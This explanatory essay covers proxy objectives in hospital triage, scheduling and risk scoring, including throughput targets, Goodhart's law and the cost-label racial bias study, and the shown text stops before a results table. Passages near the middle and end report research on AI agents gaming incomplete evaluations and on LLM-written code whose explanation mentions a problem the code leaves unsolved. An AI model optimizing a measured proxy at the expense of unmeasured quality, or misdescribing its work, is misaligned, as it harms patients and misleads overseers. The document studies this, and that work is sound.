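# Throughput Targets as Proxy Objectives in AI Triage and Scheduling Systems

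## What do triage and scheduling systems optimize?

Hospitals and clinics use triage, scheduling and resource allocation to decide who gets care, in what order, and how much. Nurses, booking clerks and managers have long done this work by judgment and rule of thumb. Software now does part of it, scoring patients by predicted risk, proposing appointment times and suggesting who should get a scarce bed. These programs need a number to optimize, but hospital databases don't record how much each patient needs care. Designers therefore use a number the hospital does have, such as cost, waiting time or length of stay. How well the program directs care then depends largely on how closely that number tracks need.

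### Sorting, booking and sharing out

Triage means sorting patients by how soon a clinician must see them. In Australia, a nurse at the entrance of the emergency department puts each arrival into one of five categories. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024), a training manual for triage nurses, gives the maximum wait as zero for category 1 and 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes for categories 2 to 5. Under-triage, which is choosing a category that is not urgent enough, puts the patient at risk, and over-triage puts the other people in the waiting room at risk.

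Scheduling means assigning patients to times. General practices in England alone delivered about 383 million appointments in the year to June 2025. *Stochastic Appointment Scheduling with Patient-and-Time-Dependent Probability Distributions* (Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi, 2026) describes a morning in a family doctor's practice when a new patient with several chronic conditions takes a long time, a returning patient needs a few minutes, some patients get stuck in traffic, and some never come. The paper cites a review of 105 studies in which the average no-show rate for outpatients was about 23%.

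Resource allocation means deciding who gets something when there is not enough for everyone. *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments* (2026) gives the example of a hospital with more seriously ill patients than beds equipped for close monitoring. Scheduling determines when each patient gets a service, while allocation may leave some patients without it. In practice the two can overlap, because a long enough wait has the same effect as a refusal.

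### Need, urgency, benefit and throughput

Need is how much a patient's health calls for care, whether or not any record shows it. In *Medical need and health need* (2023), the philosopher Ben Davies discusses defining need as a shortfall from optimal health. He points out that if every shortfall counts, this definition does little to direct resources without further considerations such as severity. Urgency, a narrower concept, is how quickly a clinician must see the patient to prevent deterioration or further suffering. The Australian manual warns nurses that a low-urgency patient may still be severely ill. Benefit is how much a given service would improve the patient's health. Throughput is the number of patients, scans or cases that a service completes in a given time.

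Three hypothetical patients in a hospital eye department show how much these can differ. One surgeon is free and can take them in any order. Ada is nearly blind from advanced glaucoma and in constant pain. Treatment can ease the pain and slow further loss over the coming weeks, but it cannot restore the sight she has lost, and her visit will take an hour. Ben has a metal splinter in one eye that has to come out today, before an infection starts. Removing it takes ten minutes, and his eyes are otherwise healthy. Clara has cataracts and can no longer read or drive. She could wait months without getting much worse, and a 25-minute operation would give her years of good sight.

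| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Ada | Clara | Ben |
| Urgency | Ben | Ada | Clara |
| Benefit | Clara | Ben | Ada |
| Throughput (shortest case first) | Ben | Clara | Ada |

All four orders differ, and none is unreasonable. Ada, who is very sick, comes first on need but last on both benefit and throughput.

Not everyone would accept these definitions. According to *Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion*, some writers take need to mean how badly off a person is, others take it to mean capacity to benefit, and others think a claim of need depends on both. If need means capacity to benefit, Clara has the greatest need and Ada the least. Norway's national principles for setting priorities, described in *Needs assessment in long-term care*, keep the ideas separate. Priority rises with the severity of the condition (including pain and loss of function as well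 as the risk of death) and with the expected benefit of the measure, and falls with the resources the measure uses. Decision-makers must then weigh the three against one another. Hospitals' documents tend to mix them. In *Operationalisation of health equity principles in physiotherapy hospital triage policies*, researchers counted 135 references to perceived health need and 38 to greater potential to benefit. Davies thinks such vagueness harms people, because it makes it easier for powerful and well-resourced groups to get their own claims classed as needs.

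### Four places where a proxy can enter

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Proxies can enter a system at four points, and all four may affect the same patient. Suppose Irene is 76, has heart failure and lives alone. She has put off several check-ups because she had no way to get there.

Irene's health system runs a program of extra nurse visits for people with complex illness, and a prediction model scores everyone who might join. The model's developers trained it to predict a recorded quantity, called its label. The program's managers want to know how much Irene would gain from the visits, but nobody can observe that. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes the substitutions that designers make in models of this type. They assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most, and many then equate the greatest needs with the greatest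 costs, which they can predict from past costs. Irene cost little last year because she stayed at home. The model predicts that she will cost little next year, which may well be right but does not help her.

Medical diagnoses can have the same weakness as cost when used as labels. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model of diabetes risk that was trained on doctors' diagnoses, so its training data counted people with undiagnosed diabetes as healthy. Compared with a fuller measure, which also counted people whose blood tests showed the disease, the model underestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

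A score affects care only when someone uses a rule to act on it. The rule is usually a cut-off, and only patients who score above it get the nurse visits. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) notes that the cut-off may come from an organization's budget or from a judgment of how harmful it is to miss someone who needed help compared with helping someone who did not. If the program has 200 places, the cut-off falls at the 200th-ranked patient, so it depends on staffing.

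The rule also settles whether the program goes by need or by benefit. Write $Y(0)$ for a bad outcome, say an emergency admission, if the patient gets no extra help, and $Y(1)$ for the same outcome with help. $X$ is what the record shows about the patient and $t$ is the cut-off. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, adapted to a bad outcome, the two rules are:

- help if $E[Y(0)\mid X] > t$, which selects people at high risk without help;
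- help if $E[Y(0)-Y(1)\mid X] > t$, which selects people whose risk the help would reduce most.

In an invented example, Irene's chance of an emergency admission is 40% without nurse visits and 20% with them, because a nurse would notice that she has muddled her tablets. Her neighbor George's chance is 60% without visits and 55% with them. Ranking by risk without visits puts George first, while ranking by the effect of the visits puts Irene first. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons to put the worst-off first, but they want organizations to make the choice openly. They also find that most systems in practice use neither quantity and instead predict $E[Y\mid X]$, the outcome averaged over whatever help past patients happened to receive. As a result, patients who did well because they had intensive care look like patients who never needed it.

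Irene does get a clinic appointment, and a scheduling program picks the time. Here the proxy sits in the objective, the quantity that an algorithm is set to make as large or as small as possible. Khalilpourazari and Hashemi Doulabi minimize a weighted sum:

$$w_1 \times \text{doctor's idle time} + w_2 \times \text{patients' waiting time} + w_3 \times \text{overtime}$$

The model minimizes a weighted sum of minutes, which has no term for how ill a patient is. Illness can enter through the forecast of how long the appointment will take, which the model uses alongside the probability that the patient will not turn up. Even the best classical booking rule produces a sum 97% higher, on average, than the model's schedules do, but the model does not measure changes in patients' health.

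That seems defensible for a single morning, since everyone on the list who turns up will see the doctor. The earlier decisions about whom to book and how many weeks ahead matter more. *Data in ambulatory care logistics* (Zander and Reuter-Oppermann, 2025) reviews the objectives that planners use at each stage. For these earlier decisions, they include fewer rejected requests, shorter waits for an appointment, higher profit and sometimes fairness between types of patient. Urgency appears mostly as an input that planners sort by.

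Before her appointment, Irene becomes breathless and goes to an emergency department in England. Managers there work to the fourth proxy, a throughput target, which is a goal set on throughput or a closely related measure such as waiting time, slot use or length of stay. The standard is that 95% of patients should go home or to a ward within four hours. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 60.5% did so at major departments in 2025. Irene needs a bed on a ward, and the ward is full, while a young man with a sprained wrist could leave in forty minutes. Ian Higginson, president of the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), complained in *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026) that staff "are being asked to focus on the least sick patients" for the sake of slightly better headline statistics. His remark is testimony rather than measurement, and his profession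 has a stake in the matter, but the pressure he describes is easy to believe because each patient counts once toward the target, however sick. This is a plain case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone makes it a target.

Different people made these four choices. A vendor's data scientists may have picked the label, a program manager the cut-off, a scheduling analyst the weights and a government the four-hour target. Zander and Reuter-Oppermann observe that planners often make decisions separately because the whole problem is too complex, even though making them together generally gives better results. Improving one choice does not fix the others. If Irene's health system replaced its cost label with a careful measure of illness, she might get her nurse visits, but she would still wait behind the patient with the sprained wrist.

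AI models that write analysis code now make some of these choices. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 large language models (LLMs) from OpenAI and Anthropic to build risk predictors from records in which past treatment had affected the outcomes. The correct target was risk without the intervention. In the health care task, with no hint in the prompt, none of the six older models produced code that estimated this target, and the five newer ones did so in 2% of responses. In 40% of the newer models' responses, the written explanation mentioned the problem but the code didn't solve it. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption behind it and the procedure, success rose to 99–100% across the study, so the models had the ability but lacked the specification. Human reviewers may not supply that specification either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic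 study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favor.

### Why designers use proxies at all

Hospitals record the data they need to get paid and to operate. Much health care data exists to support insurance billing and was not collected for prediction, so Liu and colleagues dispute the view that predicting cost is a naive mistake. Ziad Obermeyer, the health policy researcher who led the best-known study of a cost-based risk score, acknowledged the appeal of cost in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. He said it summarizes a great deal of health need in one figure, appears in many data sets, and needs no cleaning. Times are nearly as convenient, since emergency departments log when patients arrive and leave, and bed-days can be calculated from admission and discharge dates.

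The things that made Irene's case serious are recorded less reliably. Pain gets into the record only if somebody asks about it and writes down the answer. *Bias in medical AI* says that help at home is probably missing from most patient records or scattered through free-text notes. Hospitals have diagnostic codes for social problems such as unstable housing, but clinicians may rarely enter them. One reason, according to *Development and assessment of a natural language processing model*, is that insurers do not typically pay for dealing with such problems. *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* reports that when people delay care because of its cost, conditions that they describe themselves are often absent from their records. These gaps are widest for people who have trouble reaching a doctor, so a proxy built on the record will tend to understate their needs.

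Even the clinical criteria rely on proxies. *Are 5-level triage systems improved by using a symptom based approach?* notes that there is no settled consensus on what makes a case truly urgent. Researchers therefore test triage scales against indicators they select. Anyone who has to put patients in order must use some proxy.

### What throughput is good for

Throughput matters to patients as well as accountants. A ward with 30 beds and an average stay of six days can admit five patients a day. If the average stay falls to five days, it can admit six, with no new beds or nurses. The sixth patient may be somebody like Irene, lying on a trolley downstairs. On an average day in the period that RCEM examined, 12,906 patients were medically fit to leave hospital but still there, leaving fewer beds for others. Handling minor cases quickly can also help. *Performance of triage systems in emergency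 care* notes that when nurses correctly identify low-urgency patients, the department runs more efficiently and the truly urgent wait less.

Longer delays are also associated with higher mortality. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), in *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025), followed 6.7 million people who had attended major emergency departments with problems that did not need immediate care. Compared with people who spent two hours there, the odds of dying within 30 days of leaving were 1.6 times as high for those who spent six hours and 2.1 times as high for those who spent twelve. The analysis adjusted for age, medical history, main complaint and many other factors. The ONS does not say that waiting caused the deaths, because it had no data on crowding and some patients stay longer because they need specialist attention.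 RCEM goes further and estimates 15,860 excess deaths in England in 2025, using a published ratio of one extra death for every 72 patients who wait eight to twelve hours for admission. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the ratio.

Still, everyone in this argument accepts that long waits can do harm, and RCEM wants hospitals to keep to the four-hour standard. Its complaint is about which patients hospitals move. Sending the patient with the sprained wrist home sooner improves the four-hour figure but does not free a ward bed for Irene, who is waiting for one.

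## Why can a better score mean worse care?

A service judged by how many patients it sees has a reason to prefer quick cases, like the man with the sprained wrist. Whether this does harm depends on how much good quick and slow visits each do. The example of a small invented clinic shows the arithmetic.

### A clinic with 480 minutes

One doctor has 480 minutes for appointments today. 28 people have simple problems that take 10 minutes each, and 9 have complex problems that take 40 minutes each. Seeing all 37 would take 640 minutes, so the doctor can't see everyone.

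If the manager sets the booking program to maximize the number of patients, it books all 28 simple patients, which takes 280 minutes, and fits 5 complex patients into the remaining 200. If the manager puts complex patients first, the program books all 9 of them and fits 12 simple patients into the remaining 120 minutes. A simple visit counts as 1 unit of good and a complex visit as $r$ units.

| Order | Patients | Total benefit | If $r=3$ | If $r=6$ |
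|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple first | 28 + 5 = 33 | $28+5r$ | 43 | 58 |
| Complex first | 12 + 9 = 21 | $12+9r$ | 39 | 66 |

When a complex visit does six times as much good as a simple one, booking simple patients first serves 57% more patients but does 12% less good. When a complex visit does only three times as much good, booking simple patients first also does more good overall. If $r$ is the good done by a complex visit relative to a simple one, the two booking orders do equal good when $28+5r=12+9r$, which gives $r=4$. The threshold is 4 because a complex visit takes as long as four simple ones. The manager only needs to know whether $r$ is above or below 4, but can't tell from the patient count, because booking simple patients first gives a count of 33 in both cases.

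The count can also rise for good reasons. Suppose a clerk takes over some paperwork and complex visits shrink to 30 minutes without losing value. With complex patients first and $r=6$, the clinic now sees 30 people instead of 21, and total benefit rises from 66 to 75. On a monthly report, this increase in the count would look much like the one the manager could get by turning complex patients away.

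If the same mix of new patients arrives every day and the program keeps booking simple patients first, the backlog of complex patients grows by 4 a day and reaches 80 after 20 working days. If the program books complex patients first, the backlog is 320 simple patients instead. No booking order can prevent a backlog, because demand exceeds the clinic's capacity.

### Who should wait?

Often every patient will be treated eventually, and the only question is the order. Under the $c\mu$ rule, a well-known result in queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines), the doctor first treats the type of patient with the highest $c\times\mu$. Here $c$ is the harm done by keeping one such patient waiting for one more unit of time, and $\mu$ is the service rate, or how many such patients the doctor could treat in that time. *Whittle Indexability in Egalitarian Processor Sharing Systems* (2017) gives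 the service time as $1/\mu$, so the clinic's simple patients, who take 10 minutes each, have a $\mu$ of 6 an hour, and its complex patients, who take 40 minutes each, have a $\mu$ of 1.5 an hour.

The rule follows from comparing two patients, one simple and one complex. If the simple patient goes first, the complex one waits an extra 10 minutes, for a penalty of $10c_{\text{complex}}$. If the complex patient goes first, the simple one waits an extra 40 minutes, for a penalty of $40c_{\text{simple}}$. Putting the complex patient first is therefore better only if that patient's penalty per minute is more than four times the simple patient's. Repeating this comparison between neighbors puts the whole queue in order of $c\mu$. *An asymptotic optimality result for the multiclass queue with finite buffers* (2014) traces the rule to Smith and to Cox and Smith, and describes it as exactly optimal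 when the penalty for delay grows in proportion to time.

If $c$ is the same for everyone, only $\mu$ matters and the rule becomes shortest job first, which minimizes the average wait. A manager who sets a program to minimize average waiting time has therefore assumed, perhaps without noticing, that an hour's delay harms a patient with chest pain no more than one with a sore wrist. The assumption matters most when demand is close to capacity because, as *An asymptotic optimality result* points out, nearly all the waiting then falls on whichever type of patient has the lowest priority.

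A constant $c$ also describes many illnesses poorly, because the tenth hour of waiting does more harm than the first. The generalized $c\mu$ rule replaces $c$ with the harm from a little more delay at the current queue length, so a neglected group moves up as its line grows. *Asymptotic optimality of the generalized cμ rule under model uncertainty* (2020) proves that this rule is optimal in the limit of a very busy system. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) presents an index that does better in simulations, but also gives a case where the index fails. When two types of patient have the same harm from delay and the same treatment times but arrive at different rates, first come, first served is best, and the index departs from it.

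All these rules assume that the harm from delay is already known. To use them properly, a hospital would have to estimate how much waiting harms each kind of patient, which is much harder than looking up how long appointments take.

### When staff divide their attention

Unlike the clinic's booking program, which only follows its instructions, doctors and nurses have several duties at once and decide how to divide their attention, so a target for one duty affects the others. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom give the standard analysis in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Their running example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and writing, which the tests don't measure.

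In the model, an employer cannot observe effort directly and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus on whatever it can measure. Suppose it can measure task 1, with some error, but not task 2. If the best plan includes effort on both tasks, the best bonus rate is

$$\alpha_1=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ describe how the burden on the worker grows within each task, and $C_{12}$ describes how effort on one task changes the burden of effort on the other. The denominator accounts for risk. In it, $\sigma_1^2$ is the noise in the measure, which makes pay unpredictable, and $r$ is how much the worker dislikes that unpredictability. This $r$ is unrelated to the clinic's $r$.

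The numerator matters more for hospitals. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, $C_{12}$ is positive, and the employer has to subtract the value of the neglected work from the value of the bonus. The best bonus can then fall to zero or below. If the tasks help each other, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best bonus grows. Hurrying patients out of a ward competes with explaining their medicines to them, but ordering blood tests early both shortens the stay and gives the doctor an earlier diagnosis. A length-of-stay target could therefore do harm or good, depending on how staff meet it.

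Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a job in which the unmeasured task is essential and the worker can move attention freely between tasks. They prove that any bonus for the measured task then draws all the worker's attention to it, which makes the work worthless, so a fixed wage is best. They assume the worker will put in a reasonable day without a bonus and doesn't care how that time is divided between the tasks. Most nurses do care, so a modest target will probably shift only some of their attention, but the shift should still be toward the measured task.

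For example, in 2000 the government set out to cut the maximum wait for a hospital admission in England from about 18 months to 6 by the end of 2005, and it put heavy pressure on managers to meet the target. *Space, place and (waiting) time* reports that waits began to fall while hospitals did little extra work. Hospitals were meeting the target, which measured waiting time but not urgency, by admitting the longest waiters ahead of people with more urgent needs.

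One remedy in the model is to give one person the measurable tasks, with strong incentives, and another person the rest. An emergency department could similarly judge a separate minor-injuries team on speed and set no speed target for the staff who treat the sickest patients.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the model to AI agents. They assume that an agent's output has several valuable qualities and that the evaluation covers only some of them. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behavior. The agent then gives an unmeasured quality a weight of only $(1-\lambda)w$, where $w$ is its true weight. Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured qualities never get more effort than they should and usually get less, and that the total value of the work falls.

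Total quality can fall while measured quality rises. Suppose an agent divides 100 units of effort between two equally valuable qualities, each of which grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is 50 and 50. If the evaluation covers one quality at its true weight and $\lambda$ is one half, the agent puts 80 units into the measured quality and 20 into the other. Compared with the even split, measured quality rises by 26%, unmeasured quality falls by 37%, and the total falls by 5%. A manager who looked only at the measured quality would see a large improvement. Wang and Huang call the distortion inevitable, which is true in their model, but it can be tiny. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the total falls by just over 0.1%.

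### What happens to the things left out

In that example the neglected quality still gets some effort, because the agent partly shares the designer's aims. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an optimizer that does not share them at all. In the paper's model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. The attributes all draw on the same limited resources, so once those are fully used, increasing one attribute means reducing another. The designer gives the optimizer an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the optimizer keeps raising its score on that objective as far as it can.

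The original example is a website that recommends content, but its numbers also suit a hospital ward. Suppose four quantities matter: the number of patients treated, the speed of turning beds around, the time spent explaining things to patients, and the amount of follow-up after discharge. The true value of the ward's work is the sum of the four. None can go below zero, and because staff are limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective includes only the first two.

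| Stage | Patients, speed | Explaining, follow-up | Score on the objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1 | 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1, 7.1 | 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimizer improves the ward, because the ward was neglecting speed. After the midpoint, the score keeps rising while the true value falls, eventually to below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles, every attribute omitted from the score ends at its minimum. This is because, if any follow-up remained, the optimizer could still raise its score by cutting a little of it and using the time to treat more patients, so the process would not have settled.

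An attribute at its minimum need not be a disaster. Whether the loss has a limit depends on a further condition. For every level of true value, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, which tends to happen when returns diminish. When this condition holds and some omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete objective eventually takes true value below any given level. When it fails, at least one incomplete objective lets the optimizer raise its score as far as possible while true value keeps returning to some fixed level.

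Several of these assumptions don't hold in hospitals. Laws, staffing rules and professional standards set minimums for much of what an objective omits, which limits the loss. Managers can stop at the midpoint, if they can tell where it is. They can also try to hold the omitted attributes fixed so that every gain in the score is a real gain, but this is difficult for attributes that nobody has listed. Or they can keep changing the objective to favor whatever matters most at the moment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works in small steps if the optimizer doesn't waste resources.

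The assumption least likely to hold in a hospital is that every attribute always uses up resources. If follow-up calls prevent readmissions, they free beds, and even a program that optimized only for throughput would keep making them.

A score that includes everything that matters can still lead to worse care if it weights those things wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such objectives, after reporting Neth's criticism that the earlier model leaves out objectives that include every attribute in too simple a form. In its example, a restaurant program counts both meals and customer satisfaction but can still sacrifice satisfaction completely. The same problem occurs on a small scale in the clinic if the manager gives complex visits a weight of 3 when the correct weight is 6, because the program still books simple patients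 first. A weight of 5 is also wrong, but it produces the right schedule. The paper proves that very bad objectives of this kind can exist, but it does not address how often designers would choose one.

Throughput is mostly a means to an end, which adds a complication. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes an example in which an objective gives a small reward for reaching a useful intermediate state. The best policy for that objective is to stay there forever, because moving on to the real goal means a long time without reward. A hospital that counts discharges has a milder version of this problem, since a patient who goes home too early and has to be readmitted adds two discharges to the count.

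The harm a flawed target can do depends heavily on how hard the system optimizes it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractical amount of information. One of their assumptions is that knowing how good one outcome is reveals little about most others. A program that can only move appointments around is far from the setting of this proof. Their other result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is closer to hospital conditions. It shows that if a penalty keeps the optimizer near a harmless starting policy, even an objective that carries very little information can improve on that policy.

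### Goodhart's law in a hospital

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular wording, about a measure that becomes a target, came later from Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide the failures now called Goodhart’s law into four types and add that several often happen at once.

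Regressional failure comes from error in the measure. Choosing the highest scores favors patients whose scores are too high. Suppose the nurse-visit program takes the 200 patients with the highest risk scores. Some score high only because they had one terrible year after a car crash. As a group, the 200 will be healthier than their scores suggest, though still sicker than everyone else. Every inexact measure has this problem, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest type of failure to beat, because a statistician can correct for it with Bayes' rule.

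How much damage such errors do depends on how large the rare ones get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the measure as $M=G+\xi$, the goal plus an error, and ask what happens to $G$ among cases with $M$ above a rising cut-off $m$. If both parts follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, then

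$$E[G\mid M>m]\approx\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the variances of the goal and the error and $c$ is their covariance. With $a=4$, $b=1$ and $c=0$, raising the cut-off by 10 points raises the expected goal by about 8. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. Among the very top cases the measure hardly correlates with the goal any more, yet selecting on it still works.

Raising the cut-off can make results worse when errors have heavy tails, meaning that a few are enormous. In one of their examples, large errors tend to occur with low true values, and the expected value of the goal falls to its minimum as the cut-off rises. A cost score would fail in a similar way if a typing mistake occasionally added three zeros to a bill. A program with 200 places would waste a few on patients with mistyped bills, while a program with two places might waste both.

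Extremal failure happens when optimization pushes a measure into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Slot use is an example. In the simplest textbook queue, with random arrivals and visits that average 20 minutes, a doctor who is busy for a fraction $\rho$ of the day has an average wait of $20\times\rho/(1-\rho)$ minutes. The wait is 80 minutes when the doctor is busy 80% of the time, three hours at 90%, and more than 16 hours at 98%. A planner who had only seen clinics at 60% to 80% could reasonably think an idle slot was pure waste.

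Causal failure happens when someone changes a measure without changing what made it informative. Patients move quickly through an emergency department when the wards have free beds, which are also good for their care, so quick departures are a sign that the hospital is running well. Ordering staff to move patients out faster shortens the times but creates no beds, so this failure can occur even when nobody cheats.

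In adversarial failure, other people exploit the measure for their own goals. New Zealand's government set hospitals a six-hour target for emergency department stays. *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target* found that hospitals gamed the target and got better at doing so the longer it ran. It suggests that senior managers' strategies may have mattered far more than the morals of individual clinicians.

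### Was the measure ever any good?

People use Goodhart's law to explain two problems that need different fixes. In one, the label was wrong from the start. Irene's costs understated her illness before anyone used them to make decisions, so the error didn't come from people changing their behavior to meet a target, and there was no cheating to stop. Developers can find such errors in old records by comparing the label with a better measure of health, as researchers did when they used blood tests to check the diabetes model. They can then fix the problem by having the model predict something else. The clinic has a similar problem, because its patient count stays accurate but doesn't measure how much good each visit does.

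The other problem is that a sound measure can decay when people are under pressure to improve their score on it. Old records can't show this. Suppose doctors review a sample of charts every year and judge how many of the patients who left within six hours had received all the care they needed. If the figure was 95% before the target and 80% two years later, the measure has probably decayed. If it was 80% all along, it was a poor measure from the start. One comparison soon after the target begins isn't enough, because hospitals can improve with practice, as New Zealand's did.

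A measure distorted by pressure to meet a target may become reliable again if managers ease that pressure. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on the New Zealand research, therefore separates the measure from the target. To run safely, emergency departments need to know how long patients stay, and they can keep recording this whether or not anyone sets a limit. The six-hour limit is only a proxy for the aim of preventing inappropriately long waits.

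Both problems can affect the same number. If clinics learned that higher bills got their patients into the nurse-visit program, some would bill more. The label, already unfair to Irene, would become less accurate for everyone else too. Replacing cost with a measure of illness would correct her score but give clinics the same reason to exaggerate illness.

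## What happened when health costs stood in for health needs?

Irene's cost-based risk score has a real counterpart. Hospitals across the United States bought a commercial score that ranked patients for extra nursing care by their predicted cost. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm, but this team had its input data, label and scores, along with the patients' health records, so they could work out where the error came from.

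### The program and the score

A large academic hospital used the score for its "high-risk care management" program. Such programs give people with complex illnesses a team of dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments, and help coordinating their care. Places are expensive, so hospitals use scores to decide which patients to consider.

For each round of enrollment, the software scored every patient from the previous year's insurance claims. The claims gave age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The developers left out race. The software was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile of the score for the program. It referred everyone above the 55th to their primary care doctor, who received more information about the patient and considered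 whether the program would help.

The sample covered primary care patients from 2013 to 2015 whose insurance contracts made the hospital bear some of the financial risk of their care. Of these patients, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. Their average age was 51. All had insurance, mostly commercial, so a lack of coverage can't explain the results.

To test the score against an independent measure of illness, the researchers used the hospital's electronic records to count each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure. A count is a poor measure of severity, so they also compared blood pressure and laboratory results for blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anemia. If the program had quickly made its patients healthier, an accurate score would have looked wrong, so they ran further checks to rule out a large effect on these measures within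 the year.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile, where automatic selection began, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers extrapolated from published trials and long-term studies that gaps of this size imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively, but they did not count deaths in this sample.

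The researchers then simulated a program without the disparity. For example, if a White patient above the cut-off had two chronic conditions and a Black patient below it had five, the simulation gave the place to the Black patient. It repeated such swaps until the patients at the cut-off in both groups were equally ill. The swaps raised the Black share of patients whom the hospital automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

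A better algorithm would probably not have raised the Black share to 46.5%. The swaps used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a model can only predict, and moved places only from White patients to Black patients. The figure measures how large the disparity was. When the researchers trained models on other labels, the Black share changed a good deal, but by less than it did in the swaps.

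### Why the score looked fair

A common test of fairness is calibration, which asks whether patients with the same score have the same average outcome in every group. If $R$ is the score and $Y$ is the outcome, the condition is

$$E[Y\mid R,\text{Black}]=E[Y\mid R,\text{White}]$$

The answer depends on which outcome is used for $Y$. The score nearly passed when the outcome was cost, but failed when it was illness. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Black patients therefore cost 3% to 4% more than White patients at equal scores, so the score slightly understated their costs relative to those of White patients. The gap was small enough that an auditor who looked only at cost would have found little sign of bias.

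The two results can both be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. When the researchers also held the specific illnesses constant, the gap was still $1,144. Spending on Black patients was lower for inpatient surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients but cost only 12% more.

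Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the spending gap. Poorer patients may struggle to get transport, time off work or child care even when insured. Discrimination and distrust can also reduce care, and in one randomized trial Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was Black. The study doesn't establish how much each cause contributed, but any of them would lower the costs the algorithm was trained to predict.

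A cost forecast can produce this result even when it is perfectly accurate. Suppose each unit of illness leads to $1,000 of spending in group A and $700 in group B, and a program admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $5,000. Patients in group A qualify with 5 units of illness, while patients in group B need $5000/700$, or about 7.1 units. Someone with 6 units would get a place in group A, at a predicted cost of $6,000, but not in group B, at $4,200.

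Adding places doesn't remove the gap. If the program lowers its cut-off to $3,500, patients in group A get in with 3.5 units and patients in group B with 5, so those in group B still have to be 43% sicker. More data or a more powerful model wouldn't help either, because the forecasts already have no error.

Removing group membership from the model's inputs may not help, because last year's spending carries much of the same information. Suppose instead that the model is given only units of illness, not group or past spending, and that the two groups are the same size at every level of illness. It will predict the average, $850 per unit, and admit both groups at about 5.9 units. Its cost forecasts are now less accurate, too low for group A and too high for group B, but in this example its decisions are better because it treats equally sick people equally.

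In the hospital's data, the mismatch between spending and illness was correlated with race, so a model that learned to predict spending well also learned the disparity. If the mismatch had been random, as in ordinary measurement error, some sick patients in both groups would have missed out, but neither group would have had a systematic advantage.

### What other labels would have done

The researchers next trained three models on the hospital's own data, again without race, and changed only the label. One model predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers trained the models on two thirds of the sample and tested them on the rest. Each row below describes the patients one model placed at or above its 97th percentile.

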